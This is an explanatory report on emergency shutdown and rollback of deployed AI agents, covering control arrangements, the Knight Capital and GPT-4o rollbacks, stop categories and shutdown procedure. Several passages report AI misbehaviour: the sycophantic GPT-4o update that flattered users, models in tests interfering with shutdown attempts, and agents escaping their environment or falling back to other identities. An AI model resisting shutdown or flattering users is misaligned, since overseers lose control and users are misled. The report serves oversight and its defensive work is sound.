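# Emergency shutdown and rollback of deployed AI systems

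## What a deployed AI system consists of and who can change it

When an AI system starts to misbehave, an organisation that relies on it can use emergency shutdown or rollback. Emergency shutdown, popularly called a "kill switch", means stopping all or part of the running system quickly, before anyone knows the cause of the trouble. Rollback means replacing the current version with an earlier one that the organisation believes works, so that the service continues. A version is a recorded combination of model, instructions, data, tools and settings that someone can restore.

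Heavy industry has long used automatic equipment to shut down refineries and chemical plants when conditions become dangerous. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University, November 2026) starts from that precedent, but points out that with AI, the party with technical control of a switch may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. One company may have trained the model, another may have built the product around it, and a third may own the computers. Whether an organisation can stop or restore its system therefore depends on what the system contains and who controls each part.

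### The parts

When most people talk about "the AI", they mean the model, a large file of numbers produced by training on text. A computer uses it to turn one piece of text into another. On its own, the model cannot access a company's files, keep anything from one conversation to the next or send an email. People add these abilities by building software around it. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report for the United Nations University, therefore uses "AI system" for the whole combination of model, surrounding software and application that a user meets. The EU's AI Act and the OECD's AI principles use the term in roughly the same way.

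*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an assistant that handles an employee's receipts from a business trip. The assistant's instructions, called the system prompt, are ordinary sentences that the software places before every request. They might tell the assistant to flag any amount over $100 and to submit nothing until the employee has confirmed it. Anyone who can edit that text can change the assistant's behaviour without retraining the model.

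Retrieved data are documents that the software looks up and adds to the request, such as the company's travel policy. If a clerk uploads last year's policy by mistake, the assistant will give wrong answers even though nobody has touched the model. Memory is what the system stores from earlier sessions, such as the employee's usual cost centre. It accumulates with use, so the assistant may behave a little differently in December than in June even if nobody has edited it. Errors and attackers can also affect the system through memory. Liu warns that a false entry can go on shaping behaviour long after someone planted it.

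Tools are the services the system can operate, such as the calendar, the email account and the expense software. Without them, the assistant can read a receipt but cannot file it. Credentials are the keys, tokens and passwords that give the system access to those services and determine what it can do there. For example, the system can damage a database only if its credentials permit writing to it.

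The surrounding software connects these components. Engineers often call it the "harness", though usage varies, and Anthropic applies the word more narrowly to the instructions and guardrails. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) traces a single run in which the tools are a weather service and a spreadsheet. The software assembles a prompt from the incoming request, descriptions of the two tools and anything relevant from memory, such as the user's location. The model returns structured text, and the software finds any tool call in it and carries it out. In Liu's fuller account, the software also checks each proposed action against a set of permissions, adds the result to the session record and passes the record back to the model for the next step, ideally with a limit on the number of rounds.

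So the model only writes a request in text, and ordinary software with a valid password carries it out on the spreadsheet. People can therefore interrupt the process without access to the model, by removing the tool, cancelling the credential, refusing the permission or halting the loop.

The model's name is also a poor description of the system. Liu cites an early demonstration in which developers put GPT-3.5 inside a loop that let it revise its own work. Its accuracy on a set of programming exercises rose from 48.1% to 95.1%, above what the stronger GPT-4 achieved without such a loop, though this was one narrow test. WildClawBench, a more recent benchmark, provides more direct evidence. Its results change when only the surrounding software is swapped and the tasks and files stay the same.

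### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot only answers, while an agent is an AI system that also takes actions through tools. An employee using a chatbot for an expense claim photographs a hotel bill, asks which category it belongs to, and fills in the form themselves. In Anthropic's example, an agent transcribes each photograph, extracts the amount and business name, chooses a category and submits the claim through the company's own system. If the expense software flags the hotel charge for exceeding the nightly limit, the agent may find that it has no record of the limit, ask the employee whether it should fetch the policy from the shared drive, and try again with the policy. It works in a loop of planning, acting, checking the result and adjusting, until the task is done or it needs a person's input.

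If a chatbot misreads $80 as $800, the wrong number appears on the employee's screen, where they have a fair chance of noticing it. An agent that makes the same mistake may file a claim for $800, which puts the error in the finance department's records.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's "action-space" from its "autonomy". Action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how far it decides for itself how to reach a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. An agent that is allowed to search any file but change none has a small action-space, even if it plans its search freely. An agent that can use a whole computer with a browser has a much larger one. It can do more or less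 anything a person at the keyboard could do, so a list of its approved connections gives little indication of what it can reach.

IMDA also recommends that each agent have its own identity, tied to a responsible person or department and recorded in a central register. If the expense agent instead logs in with an employee's password, the company cannot cut off the agent without also locking out the employee, and its logs may not show which of the two filed a claim.

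### Three hosting arrangements

In this report, the provider is the company that makes or hosts the model. The vendor sells a finished product built on a model. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work or offers it to its own clients. One organisation can fill several roles, and supply chains can be longer (IMDA adds separate companies for platforms and for tools).

A deployer can run a model on its own machines, typically one whose developer has published the file for anyone to download. An organisation that runs everything on its own premises is responsible for all of its security and compliance, according to *Describe the shared responsibility model*, a Microsoft training page on cloud security. Once the deployer holds a copy of the file, no outside company can alter the model or take it away by changing a remote service. Stopping the model is also physically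 simple. "You literally unplug a cable," Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation says in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, a *Scientific American* article of September 2026. But the deployer's own staff need the expertise to install, secure and monitor everything.

More commonly, the deployer or its contractor writes an application that sends text to a provider's servers and receives text back. The deployer keeps its instructions, documents and own software, but the provider keeps the model and can update or retire it, so somebody on the deployer's side has to watch for such changes. At the accounting firm PwC in Singapore, an in-house development team does this for a report-drafting tool so that its users do not have to, according to a case study in IMDA's guidance. The deployer can also stop sending requests, or send them to a different model. Liu argues that an organisation can switch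 providers when it needs to if it has already built a layer for exchanging them, and otherwise has to re-engineer its system in the middle of a crisis.

In the remaining arrangement, the deployer buys a finished product, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, and receives the model, the instructions and the surrounding software as one service. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), makes the application's developer responsible in this case for the system prompt, retrieved documents and the prompts that govern tool calls. The customer remains responsible for configuration, data policy and staff training. By comparison, a customer that builds an application on a provider's platform is responsible for the system prompt and shares responsibility for retrieved documents.

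CoSAI assigns accountability, but the accountable party does not always have practical control. A vendor may be accountable for how its product retrieves documents, while the deployer's office manager is the person who can delete them. Practical control is usually divided roughly as follows, where full control of a part means being able to see it, change it, roll it back and stop it.

| Part | Model on the deployer's own machines | Provider's model, called over the internet | Vendor's finished product |
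|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Deployer has full control | Provider has full control; deployer chooses among the versions on offer and can stop calling them | Provider has full control; vendor usually chooses the version; deployer can stop using the product |
| Written instructions | Deployer has full control | Deployer has full control, except over the provider's built-in safety instructions | Vendor has full control; deployer can change only the settings on offer |
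| Retrieved data | Deployer has full control | Deployer controls its own documents; provider shares control if it hosts the search | Vendor controls the search; deployer can correct, restore or disconnect its own documents |
| Memory | Deployer has full control | Whoever stores it, often the deployer | Vendor has full control; deployer can see or delete what the product allows |
| Tools | Deployer has full control | Deployer, or the platform that supplies them | Vendor builds and changes them; deployer can usually switch connections off |
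| Credentials | Deployer has full control | Deployer for its own systems; provider for access to the model | Deployer for its own systems; vendor for everything inside the product |
| Surrounding software | Deployer has full control | Deployer, unless the provider hosts it | Vendor has full control |

Contracts and products differ, and many organisations use all three arrangements at once. Some cases also don't fit into a single column. For example, when a deployer builds its agent on a platform that supplies the planning and tool-calling software, CoSAI holds the platform company responsible for the prompts that drive both, even though the deployer wrote the instructions.

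The credentials row matters most to an organisation with no engineers. Microsoft leaves identity and access with the customer under every arrangement, so a buyer of finished products can withdraw a product's access to its mailbox or client records without asking the vendor. It can also grant less access to begin with. The drug company MSD, another of IMDA's case studies, by default confines the agents inside bought software to that software, so they cannot act across the company's other systems.

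Deployers depend on vendors for a stop button inside the product. CoSAI treats immediate human intervention as a critical requirement for every autonomous agent. It says application developers must build the mechanism, while the organisation using the application must set the policy and train people to use it. A deployer cannot carry out that policy if the vendor has not built the mechanism. IMDA notes that agents from outside companies can also be hard to observe and control. It advises deployers to ask vendors for logs of tool calls and for keys with limited scope. If these are missing, it suggests giving the agent a smaller job or choosing another vendor.

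The organisations least able to diagnose a fault also have the fewest parts they can change or restore themselves. Microsoft recommends starting with finished products because they require the least responsibility and expertise from the customer. Microsoft sells such products, but its reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because a charity with no technical staff would probably run its own model badly. Liu rightly worries that institutions with few resources will come to depend on hosted systems that they cannot easily inspect, modify or replace.

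### Why the matter became pressing in 2026

By 2026 agents were doing routine work with nobody checking each step. At Dayos, a Singapore software company described in IMDA's guidance, one agent handles about 60% of internal IT requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. Deployers also learned how quickly they could lose a part of their system that they did not control. On 12 June Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5, a leading public model, for all customers after receiving a US government directive at 5:21 p.m. The programmer Simon Willison, who was testing his connection about every minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m. Legislators were also considering the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill that would require developers of advanced AI to keep the means to throttle, suspend or shut down their products. It was still in committee when Hall wrote in September. Feldgoise and colleagues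 note that some proposals would let government officials order a shutdown themselves.

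## Rollback to an earlier version

Software engineers used rollback long before AI systems existed, because changes cause many faults. Most incidents at Google begin when someone releases new code or settings, according to *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's guidance for reliability engineers. If a service worked yesterday and someone changed it this morning, restoring yesterday's version is a sensible first step even before anyone has found the bug.

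### The routine

Suppose a contractor maintains a housing charity's assistant, which answers tenants' questions about repairs and rent. To prepare for a rollback, the contractor stores each release in a form that it can run again, well before anything goes wrong. Google's standard is that the same inputs should produce the same software a week later. Google also recommends small releases. A rollback discards everything in a release, including the useful changes, so less is lost by rolling back a release with one change than a release with twelve.

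The contractor then does a canary release, giving the new version to a small share of users for a limited time and comparing their results with everyone else's. If the new version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of traffic, 1% of all requests fail, instead of the 20% that would fail if everyone got it at once. But a 1% error rate barely shows on a chart of the whole service, so the team has to chart each version separately.

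A canary also needs enough traffic to be informative. Google advises running it long enough, and at busy enough hours, to receive a representative mix of requests. A large company may get that mix within minutes. If the charity's assistant handles 60 questions a day, a 5% canary receives three of them, and the contractor could wait more than two weeks to see a fault that affects one answer in fifty. For a service that small, it is probably better to test the new version on a fixed set of questions before anyone else uses it.

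A team can keep the old version running after it releases a new one. In a blue-green deployment, two near-identical copies of the service run side by side. The blue copy serves the public while the team installs and tests the new release on the green one. A router then directs incoming requests to green. If the new release has problems, the router can send requests back to blue within seconds, according to arc42's *Blue-green deployment*, an entry in a reference work on software quality. If the old version is no longer running, the team has to reinstall it, which takes twenty to forty minutes, according to tianpan.co's *Your AI Feature Needs a Kill Switch That Isn't a Deploy*, a practitioner's blog post. Extra running versions need upkeep, though, and *Canary Release*, a note on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, recommends running as few at once as possible.

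Google suggests monitoring a dozen measures at most, ranked by how well they reflect problems that users would notice, because overly strict limits produce false alarms, which operators start to ignore. Error codes and response times work well for an ordinary website but less well for a language model, which can return nonsense quickly and without an error. A post on tianpan.co recommends tracking answer length, refusal rate and the score on a fixed set of test questions, rerun every five or ten minutes. The post offers no data, but Microsoft's incident records also suggest that automatic monitors miss many problems. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, found that people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in the company's generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services.

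When a measure crosses its limit, a person or an automatic rule sends the traffic back to the old version. The team should then confirm that the rollback worked by checking that every server is running that version, that the error rate has returned to normal, and that the test questions get their old answers again.

### Restoring all the parts together

For most software, restoring earlier code restores the earlier behaviour. An AI system's behaviour also depends on its model, prompt, search index, tool definitions and settings, which different people may change on different days. The contractor therefore needs a single record of which versions ran together, because restoring only some of them may create a combination that nobody has tested.

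This can go wrong with the search index, for example. The software finds relevant documents using a second model, called an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists, and the software stores these lists in an index. When a tenant asks a question, the embedding model turns it into a list too, and the software fetches the passages with the most similar lists.

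This example uses lists of two numbers, though real lists contain hundreds or thousands. Suppose the old embedding model places text about repairs at (0.9, 0.1) and text about rent at (0.1, 0.9), and the new model reverses these positions. The contractor installs the new model and rebuilds the index with it, so the repairs page moves to (0.1, 0.9) and the rent page to (0.9, 0.1). When a fault appears, the contractor restores the old embedding model but forgets to restore the old index.

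A tenant now asks about a broken boiler, and the old model turns the question into (0.9, 0.1). The software scores each page by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The repairs page scores 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the rent page scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The assistant receives the rent page and may well give a fluent answer about rent, with no error message. If the two models had produced lists of different lengths, the search would probably have failed outright, which is easier to notice. The contractor can avoid both outcomes by keeping the old index until the new version has proved reliable, and restoring it together with the old model.

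Other mismatches are more obvious. Many applications set a "temperature", which controls how much a model's wording varies. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists it among the settings that Claude 4.7 and later models reject if the value differs from the default. A contractor who restores an old settings file but leaves a newer model in place could therefore see every request fail. If a release renamed a tool's "tenant" field to "household", the old prompt will still include an instruction to fill in a field that no longer exists.

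The contractor should also keep its own copy of everything it can. OpenAI used to store reusable prompts for its customers, but it told them that the service would end on 30 November 2026 and that they should move the text into their own code. A customer that kept its old prompts only with OpenAI would lose part of every earlier version of its system.

Even a rollback tool may restore only part of a system's state. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (2026) tested LangGraph, a framework for building agents that lets developers return a session to an earlier point. LangGraph restored the written record correctly. However, the server running the model also caches calculations on text the model has already processed, and that cache could still carry the abandoned part of the session into the model's next step. Both components worked as intended, but neither was designed to restore the other's state.

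### Four conditions for success

A rollback restores good service only if a good earlier version exists, someone can still run it, the change caused the fault, and the old version still works with current data.

Some faults are in every version, so rollback does not remove them. Chen and colleagues describe a weakness in which a language model can read certain characters that do not appear on a user's screen. An attacker could use these characters to hide instructions in a request. Engineers dealt with this by writing a function that strips the characters out, and rolling back to a release without that function would have left the weakness in place.

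The old version may also no longer be available. Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and retired it on 30 November. Requests to a retired model fail. A charity that moved to the recommended replacement in November and found a serious fault in December could not go back to Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available ones, though its schedule shows three months for GPT-4o, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027.

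The retirement date also depends on who hosts the model. Microsoft retires most models 18 months after launch and grants no extensions. On 31 March 2026 it retired two versions of GPT-4o on its standard service and automatically moved customers to GPT-5.1. One of those versions remained available from OpenAI for another nine months. Customers can refuse Microsoft's automatic upgrades, but then their application stops working on the retirement date. An automatic upgrade at retirement is a particular problem for rollback, because customers lose access to the old model just as the new one's faults begin to show. Deployers can reduce this risk by testing the replacement while both models are available. A deployer that runs a model on its own machines avoids the problem if it has kept the old model file.

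In other cases a system starts to fail although the deployer changed nothing. If the government changes the rules on rent increases on 1 April and the assistant's documents are from March, the previous release will give the same outdated answers as the current one. *AI Kill Switch*, a compliance vendor's blog post on risktemplate-site.pages.dev, gives a commercial example. The property company Zillow used a pricing model that overvalued homes in the volatile market of 2021, and it closed its home-buying business that November after losing more than $500 million. The post is a weak source and does not rule out that Zillow's own changes contributed, but rolling back a model trained on calmer years is unlikely to help in a turbulent market.

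A hardware fault can also look like a model fault. Chen and colleagues report that models sometimes produced gibberish because the graphics processors running them were faulty. An older model on the same processors would probably have done the same.

Finally, the data may have changed since the switch. Blue and green copies often share one database, and arc42 warns that switching back restores correct service only if the old version can still read what the new one has written. Suppose the charity's new release replaces a single "address" field with separate fields for building and flat. After a rollback, the old version will find no "address" for any tenant who registered that week. Engineers usually avoid this by adding the new fields first and deleting the old one only when they no longer expect to roll back. If the two copies have separate databases, the contractor must transfer whatever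 tenants entered while green was live. *Blue Green Deployment*, also on Fowler's site, calls these "missed" transactions. Rollback also does not undo anything an agent has already sent or paid. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on persistent agents, found that only 27 offered any kind of rollback and even fewer could reverse effects in the outside world.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

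*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, published by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2013, gives an unusually detailed account of a rollback that backfired, though the system involved was conventional automated software with no AI. Knight Capital was a US brokerage that handled about 10% of trading in listed American shares. The system was its order router, SMARS, which split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

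The New York Stock Exchange planned to open a programme for retail orders on 1 August 2012, and Knight wrote new code to take part. The code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. It reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order. Setting the flag to "yes" would start the new function, except on servers without the new code, where it would still start Power Peg.

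By then Power Peg was dangerous because it no longer stopped when a customer order was complete. It had once counted the shares traded for each order, but in 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again.

From 27 July, technicians installed the new code in stages on SMARS's eight servers. One of them missed the eighth server, and Knight had no written rule requiring a second person to check. The staged installation resembled a canary release, but it could have revealed little about the new function because the exchange's programme had not yet begun. Before the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

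When trading began, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to exchanges long after it had filled the customers' requests. Knight's technology staff searched for the cause while the system went on trading. In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This made the problem worse, because those servers then started Power Peg as well.

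Over about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million and later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges.

The fault was on the one server that had missed the release, though removing the new code was a natural response to trouble that had followed a release. The earlier version was defective, and incoming orders now carried a flag that had a different meaning in the old code. Knight met only one of the four conditions, which was that it could still run the old code. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. It also found that Knight's technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

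### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI met all four conditions when it rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, but the process still took days. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives days but no times, so the hours below are estimates counted from midday on the Friday.

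| Event | Date in 2025 | Hours after full release |
|---|---|---|
| Release begins | Thursday 24 April | – |
| Release reaches all users | Friday 25 April | 0 |
| OpenAI recognises the problem | By Sunday 27 April | About 48 |
| Interim change to the system prompt | Late Sunday night | About 60 |
| Full rollback begins | Monday 28 April | About 72 |
| Full rollback ends | Tuesday 29 April | About 96 |

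About half of the time passed before OpenAI noticed the fault. Staff then changed the system prompt the same night to reduce the harm, because new instructions are much quicker to install than another model. The rollback itself took around 24 hours, which OpenAI attributes to keeping the service stable and avoiding new faults. Free users got the old model back first and paying users later on the Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). An interim prompt like this one needs to be removed along with the faulty model, or the old model will run with instructions written to restrain the faulty one.

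Before releasing the update, OpenAI tested it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. OpenAI's standard evaluations also looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI decided to release the update because of the other results.

The choice of measure probably mattered more here than the size of the trial. The update's training had given new weight to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI also used such ratings to judge its trials. A model that flatters people may score well on these ratings, so a larger trial with the same measures could also have missed the fault.

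Organisations that used ChatGPT could only warn their staff or stop using it until OpenAI had finished.

### How often rollback is the remedy

The most direct evidence on how often rollback solves a problem comes from Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models and others for its customers. Chen and colleagues collected incidents there from June 2020 to February 2024 and found that rollback was the remedy in 15.2% of the high-severity incidents with a detailed account of the cause. Company policy prevented them from publishing how many such incidents there were.

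| Remedy | Share of incidents | What engineers did |
|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc fix | 22.4% | Improvised steps, such as blocking one abusive user |
| Self-recovery | 19.7% | Nothing; the service recovered through its own safeguards |
| Rollback | 15.2% | Restored earlier software (8.9%) or earlier settings (6.3%) |
| Configuration fix | 13.0% | Turned functions on or off, or raised a limit |
| Infrastructure fix | 12.1% | Added capacity, restarted parts or moved traffic |
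| External fix | 10.0% | Relied on a customer or partner, for example to change a prompt |
| Code fix | 7.6% | Wrote new code |

Rollback was twice as common as repairing the code, even though bugs in the code caused 21.5% of the incidents. The researchers attribute this to time pressure, since a code fix has to go through design, testing and release. In one case, customers got errors because the software that adapted models to customers' needs had become incompatible with the software that ran the models. Engineers returned the software that ran the models to an earlier version in the affected regions.

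Still, roughly five in six incidents were resolved by means other than rollback. Infrastructure problems, such as those with worn-out chips, networks and storage, were the largest group of causes, at 27.2%, and returning to an earlier release would often not have fixed them. Google has found that most incidents start with a change. The difference may arise because large AI models put so much strain on hardware. Many of the services in the study were also new, with 45.9% still in development or preview.

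*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examined all 156 high-severity incidents on a Microsoft platform for running AI models between April and June 2025. In 75 of them (48%), engineers took no action beyond monitoring. They made an urgent change to code or settings in 44 (28%), added capacity in 15 (10%), restarted machines in 14 (9%), rerouted traffic in 7 (4%) and deleted a deployment in one. The paper does not give an updated rollback rate because it does not count rollbacks separately, though some of the 44 urgent changes may have been rollbacks.

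Both studies count only the remedies that worked, so neither shows how often engineers tried a rollback that did not help. Both also describe a company with on-call engineers and stored earlier releases, yet Ranganathan and colleagues report that a quarter of incidents there took more than about 32 hours to bring under control in April 2025, and more than about 49 hours in May.

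## Emergency shutdown and how to confirm that a system has stopped

Even a well-run rollback can take a day, and sometimes there is no good version to go back to. In either case, people can stop the system first and look for the cause afterwards. Suppose the housing charity has turned its assistant into an agent that emails tenants who are behind with their rent, and a caseworker discovers that it is sending warnings to people who have paid. She can stop the emails before anyone knows whether the fault lies in the prompt, the model or the rent records.

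### What has to stop

The caseworker might begin by closing the assistant's page on the charity's website. That prevents new requests from tenants, but the agent may have other work in hand:

- A running job may be halfway through a list of 400 tenants.
- Finished emails may be waiting in the mail service's queue. The service will send them whether or not the agent that wrote them is still running.
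- A scheduled job may start the whole process again at 6:00 the next morning.
- Copies of the agent may be working for the charity's other offices. The agent may also have started sub-agents, which are helpers that do part of a task and can carry on after the main agent has stopped.
- The agent's credentials still open the mailbox and the tenant records to any program that holds them.

An emergency shutdown is complete only when all of this has stopped. An "off" button may deal with only one or two items on the list, so it matters which ones. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* notes that powerful AI systems run across many computers and that there is "no single plug to pull". The charity's agent is far smaller, but control of it may also be split, with the contractor controlling the schedule, a mail company controlling the queue and the charity's own administrator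 controlling the credentials.

### Stop categories from machine safety

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which differ in what happens to the power supply of the actuators (the motors and other moving parts). The computer that controls the machine can stay on.

For an AI agent, the closest equivalent of motor power is its credentials and tool connections, since the model by itself only produces text.

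A category 0 stop immediately cuts power to a machine's actuators. The industrial equipment maker Schneider Electric calls this an uncontrolled stop. In a robot arm, each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. The equivalent for an AI agent is to kill the program, revoke its credentials and cut its network connection all at once, which the technology publication TechTarget calls a "hard stop". This limits further harm but may leave work half done. For example, the agent may have recorded a tenant's refund in the rent ledger but not yet told the bank to pay it.

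In a category 1 stop, the machine keeps its power until it has come to rest, and then loses it. The robot arm stays on its path until it is standing still. An agent could similarly refuse new work, finish or undo its current step, and then lose its credentials. The contractor needs to set a time limit, because otherwise a step that never finishes would prevent the shutdown. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many computers, already works this way. *Termination of Pods*, a part of its manual, describes a grace period that a program gets before the system kills it.

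In a category 2 stop, the machine comes to rest under control and keeps its power. The counterpart for an AI agent is a pause, which TechTarget also calls a "session quarantine". Staff suspend the problematic session or queue without crashing the agent, and resume it once they have corrected the problem. The agent's credentials can remain valid throughout.

According to *Stop Category*, a reference page by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, machine operators may use categories 0 and 1 when there is danger, but category 2 only to change the operating mode. The same restriction makes sense for pausing an AI system. A pause is useful for checking an odd result, but an agent that still has its credentials can act again if the pause fails or someone lifts it too early. A deployer should therefore ask its vendor whether the product's "pause" button also removes access.

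The choice between categories 0 and 1 depends on how much harm one more step could do. Letting the charity's agent finish an email would result in one wrong email at most. If the agent were copying tenants' files to a stranger, the caseworker would want a category 0 stop, even if it left some records untidy.

### Levels of intervention and who holds them

People can interrupt an AI system at many points, from a single request to the electricity supply of a data centre. Feldgoise and colleagues call these points "intervention levels", and call the party with technical control of each one its "intervention owner". Every level offers narrow and broad actions. On the network, for example, someone can block one address for a while or disconnect many. Applied to an agent like the charity's, the levels look roughly like this:

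| Level | Narrow action | Broad action | Usual owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request or account | Cancel one request or session | Suspend the whole customer account | Provider or vendor, sometimes with a control for the deployer |
| Feature flag | Turn off one function, such as refunds | Turn off every AI function | Whoever runs the application |
| Tool | Disconnect the mailbox | Disconnect every tool | Deployer's administrator, contractor or vendor |
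| Credential | Disable one agent's identity | Block every agent in the organisation | Deployer's identity administrator |
| Network link | Block one address | Cut all the system's connections | Deployer's network staff or hosting company |
| Hardware | Disconnect one chip | Cut power to a data centre | Owner of the machines or data-centre operator |

Some products let an operator stop activity at several levels. According to Axios, Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft, can halt a request, a session, an agent or an entire company account. It then blocks the credentials that the agent needs. MuleSoft says the stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but this is the seller's own claim.

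A feature flag is a setting that turns a function on or off in running software without a new release. Unleash, which sells software for managing flags, gives the example of an agent that starts issuing unintended refunds. If the developers have put a flag around that behaviour, staff can disable it in one action and keep the rest of the service running. This works only where developers have already added a flag, and only when the program checks it. If the charity's agent checks the flag once at the start of each mailing, turning it off at 10:00 will not interrupt a mailing that began at 9:10.

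Stopping agents by disabling their credentials depends on how the organisation has registered them. In Entra ID, Microsoft's service for managing accounts and access, administrators can create many agents from one template, called a blueprint. Microsoft gives the example of a company with five sales assistants, each for a different region or type of customer. Because they share a blueprint, an administrator can disable all five in one action.

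According to Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant*, an Agent ID Administrator can disable one agent or a blueprint. Blocking every agent in the organisation requires a paid licence and a Conditional Access Administrator, who writes rules about which accounts may sign in. A full block takes three rules: one for agents with their own identities, one for agents that act through user accounts, and one for people who sign in to agents.

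Even these controls have gaps. Older agents may appear in the system as ordinary applications, so a rule aimed at agent identities would miss them. Microsoft also warns that when an agent identity is disabled, some of its own products may fall back to a standard application identity, which lacks the tracking and controls designed for agents. An administrator who has disabled an agent therefore has to check that it is not still running under another identity. Microsoft recommends running the organisation-wide rules in "report-only" mode first, which records what they would block without blocking it, so it is best to prepare the rules before an emergency.

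Deployers mostly cannot operate hardware controls themselves. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists kill switches on chips and limits on the connections between chips among the measures that could restrict a data centre. Axios also cites a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for chips that run only with a valid "operating license". Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Such measures are intended for very dangerous systems. Cutting power to a data centre because of one charity's emails would also stop its other users' work.

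Feldgoise and colleagues suggest looking for the least disruptive action, or combination of actions, that will halt the incident. An address filter or an access restriction may be enough to stop someone misusing a commercial model, while an agent that has escaped its intended environment may require several broad measures and a good deal of coordination. The caseworker's best first step is probably to have the agent disconnected from the mailbox, which stops further emails from leaving by that route and keeps the repairs service running. The charity's own administrator can do this, so she needs that person's telephone number before she tries to work out what went wrong.

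In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so a system must not have permission to alter its own shutdown control. In the charity's case, the agent's credentials should not allow it to change its feature flags, restore its account or edit its schedule. Because a network failure could prevent a stop command from arriving, TechTarget also recommends that the agent switch to a locked or limited mode if it loses contact with the control system.

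### Restrictions short of a stop

A full stop can be costly, which gives people a reason to hesitate. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, proposed a range of smaller measures for companies that develop advanced models. They were concerned with catastrophic risks that appear only after release, because testers missed them or because users found ways to make a model more capable. Their paper drew on the way cybersecurity teams respond to incidents and grouped the possible restrictions into five kinds:

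- The company can block particular users or groups.
- It can limit how often people use the model, for example by capping outputs per hour.
- It can restrict capabilities or features, for example by filtering outputs.
- It can prohibit particular uses, such as high-stakes applications.
- It can shut the model down, which may mean withdrawing it from the market or even destroying it.

An invented case in the paper shows how a company might use them. Company A raises customers' hourly request limit. Agents built on its model had been hitting the old limit after a few minutes, and now they become practical and popular. Journalists then discover that a political group is using such agents to destabilise a small country's government. Another network of agents is stealing trade secrets about computer chips.

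The company puts the hourly limit back but exempts pre-approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services and energy companies. Staff contact other safety-critical customers to discuss switching to a different system, and inform the relevant authorities. Over several months, the company identifies the attackers and adds more specific restrictions, then lifts the general limit.

The exemptions work in this story because the company drew up its list before the incident and still controls access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that most of these restrictions can't be enforced on a model that anyone can download.

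Two members of the US House of Representatives have since proposed graded powers in the AI Kill Switch Act, which they introduced on 23 July 2026, according to TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*.

Deployers can use the same approach on a smaller scale. The charity could let its agent draft emails but not send them, or answer questions about repairs but not about rent. It could also install a "circuit breaker", an automatic limit that halts the agent when spending or activity passes a set level. Limiting speed alone is a weak remedy when a system is already doing harm. With a cap of 20 emails an hour, a faulty agent could still send 160 wrong warnings in an eight-hour day. Blocking it from sending emails would prevent all of them, and caseworkers could still use the correct drafts.

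### Shutting down an agent in order

When restricting an agent is not enough, staff can shut it down in a set order. They block new work, cancel running and queued work, revoke credentials, cut tools and network links, preserve logs and state, and confirm from outside that everything has stopped.

Blocking new work comes first because otherwise new jobs will replace the cancelled ones. At the charity, this means closing the public page and turning off the schedule and any triggers that start the agent automatically, such as when a rent payment is missed. The contractor should do the same for every copy.

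Next, staff cancel the work already under way. The contractor stops the current mailing and any sub-agents working on it, then clears the queue. Some of that queue may be in another company's system. If the agent has already given a mail service 150 emails to deliver at noon, stopping the agent will not cancel them, so someone has to do that in the mail service.

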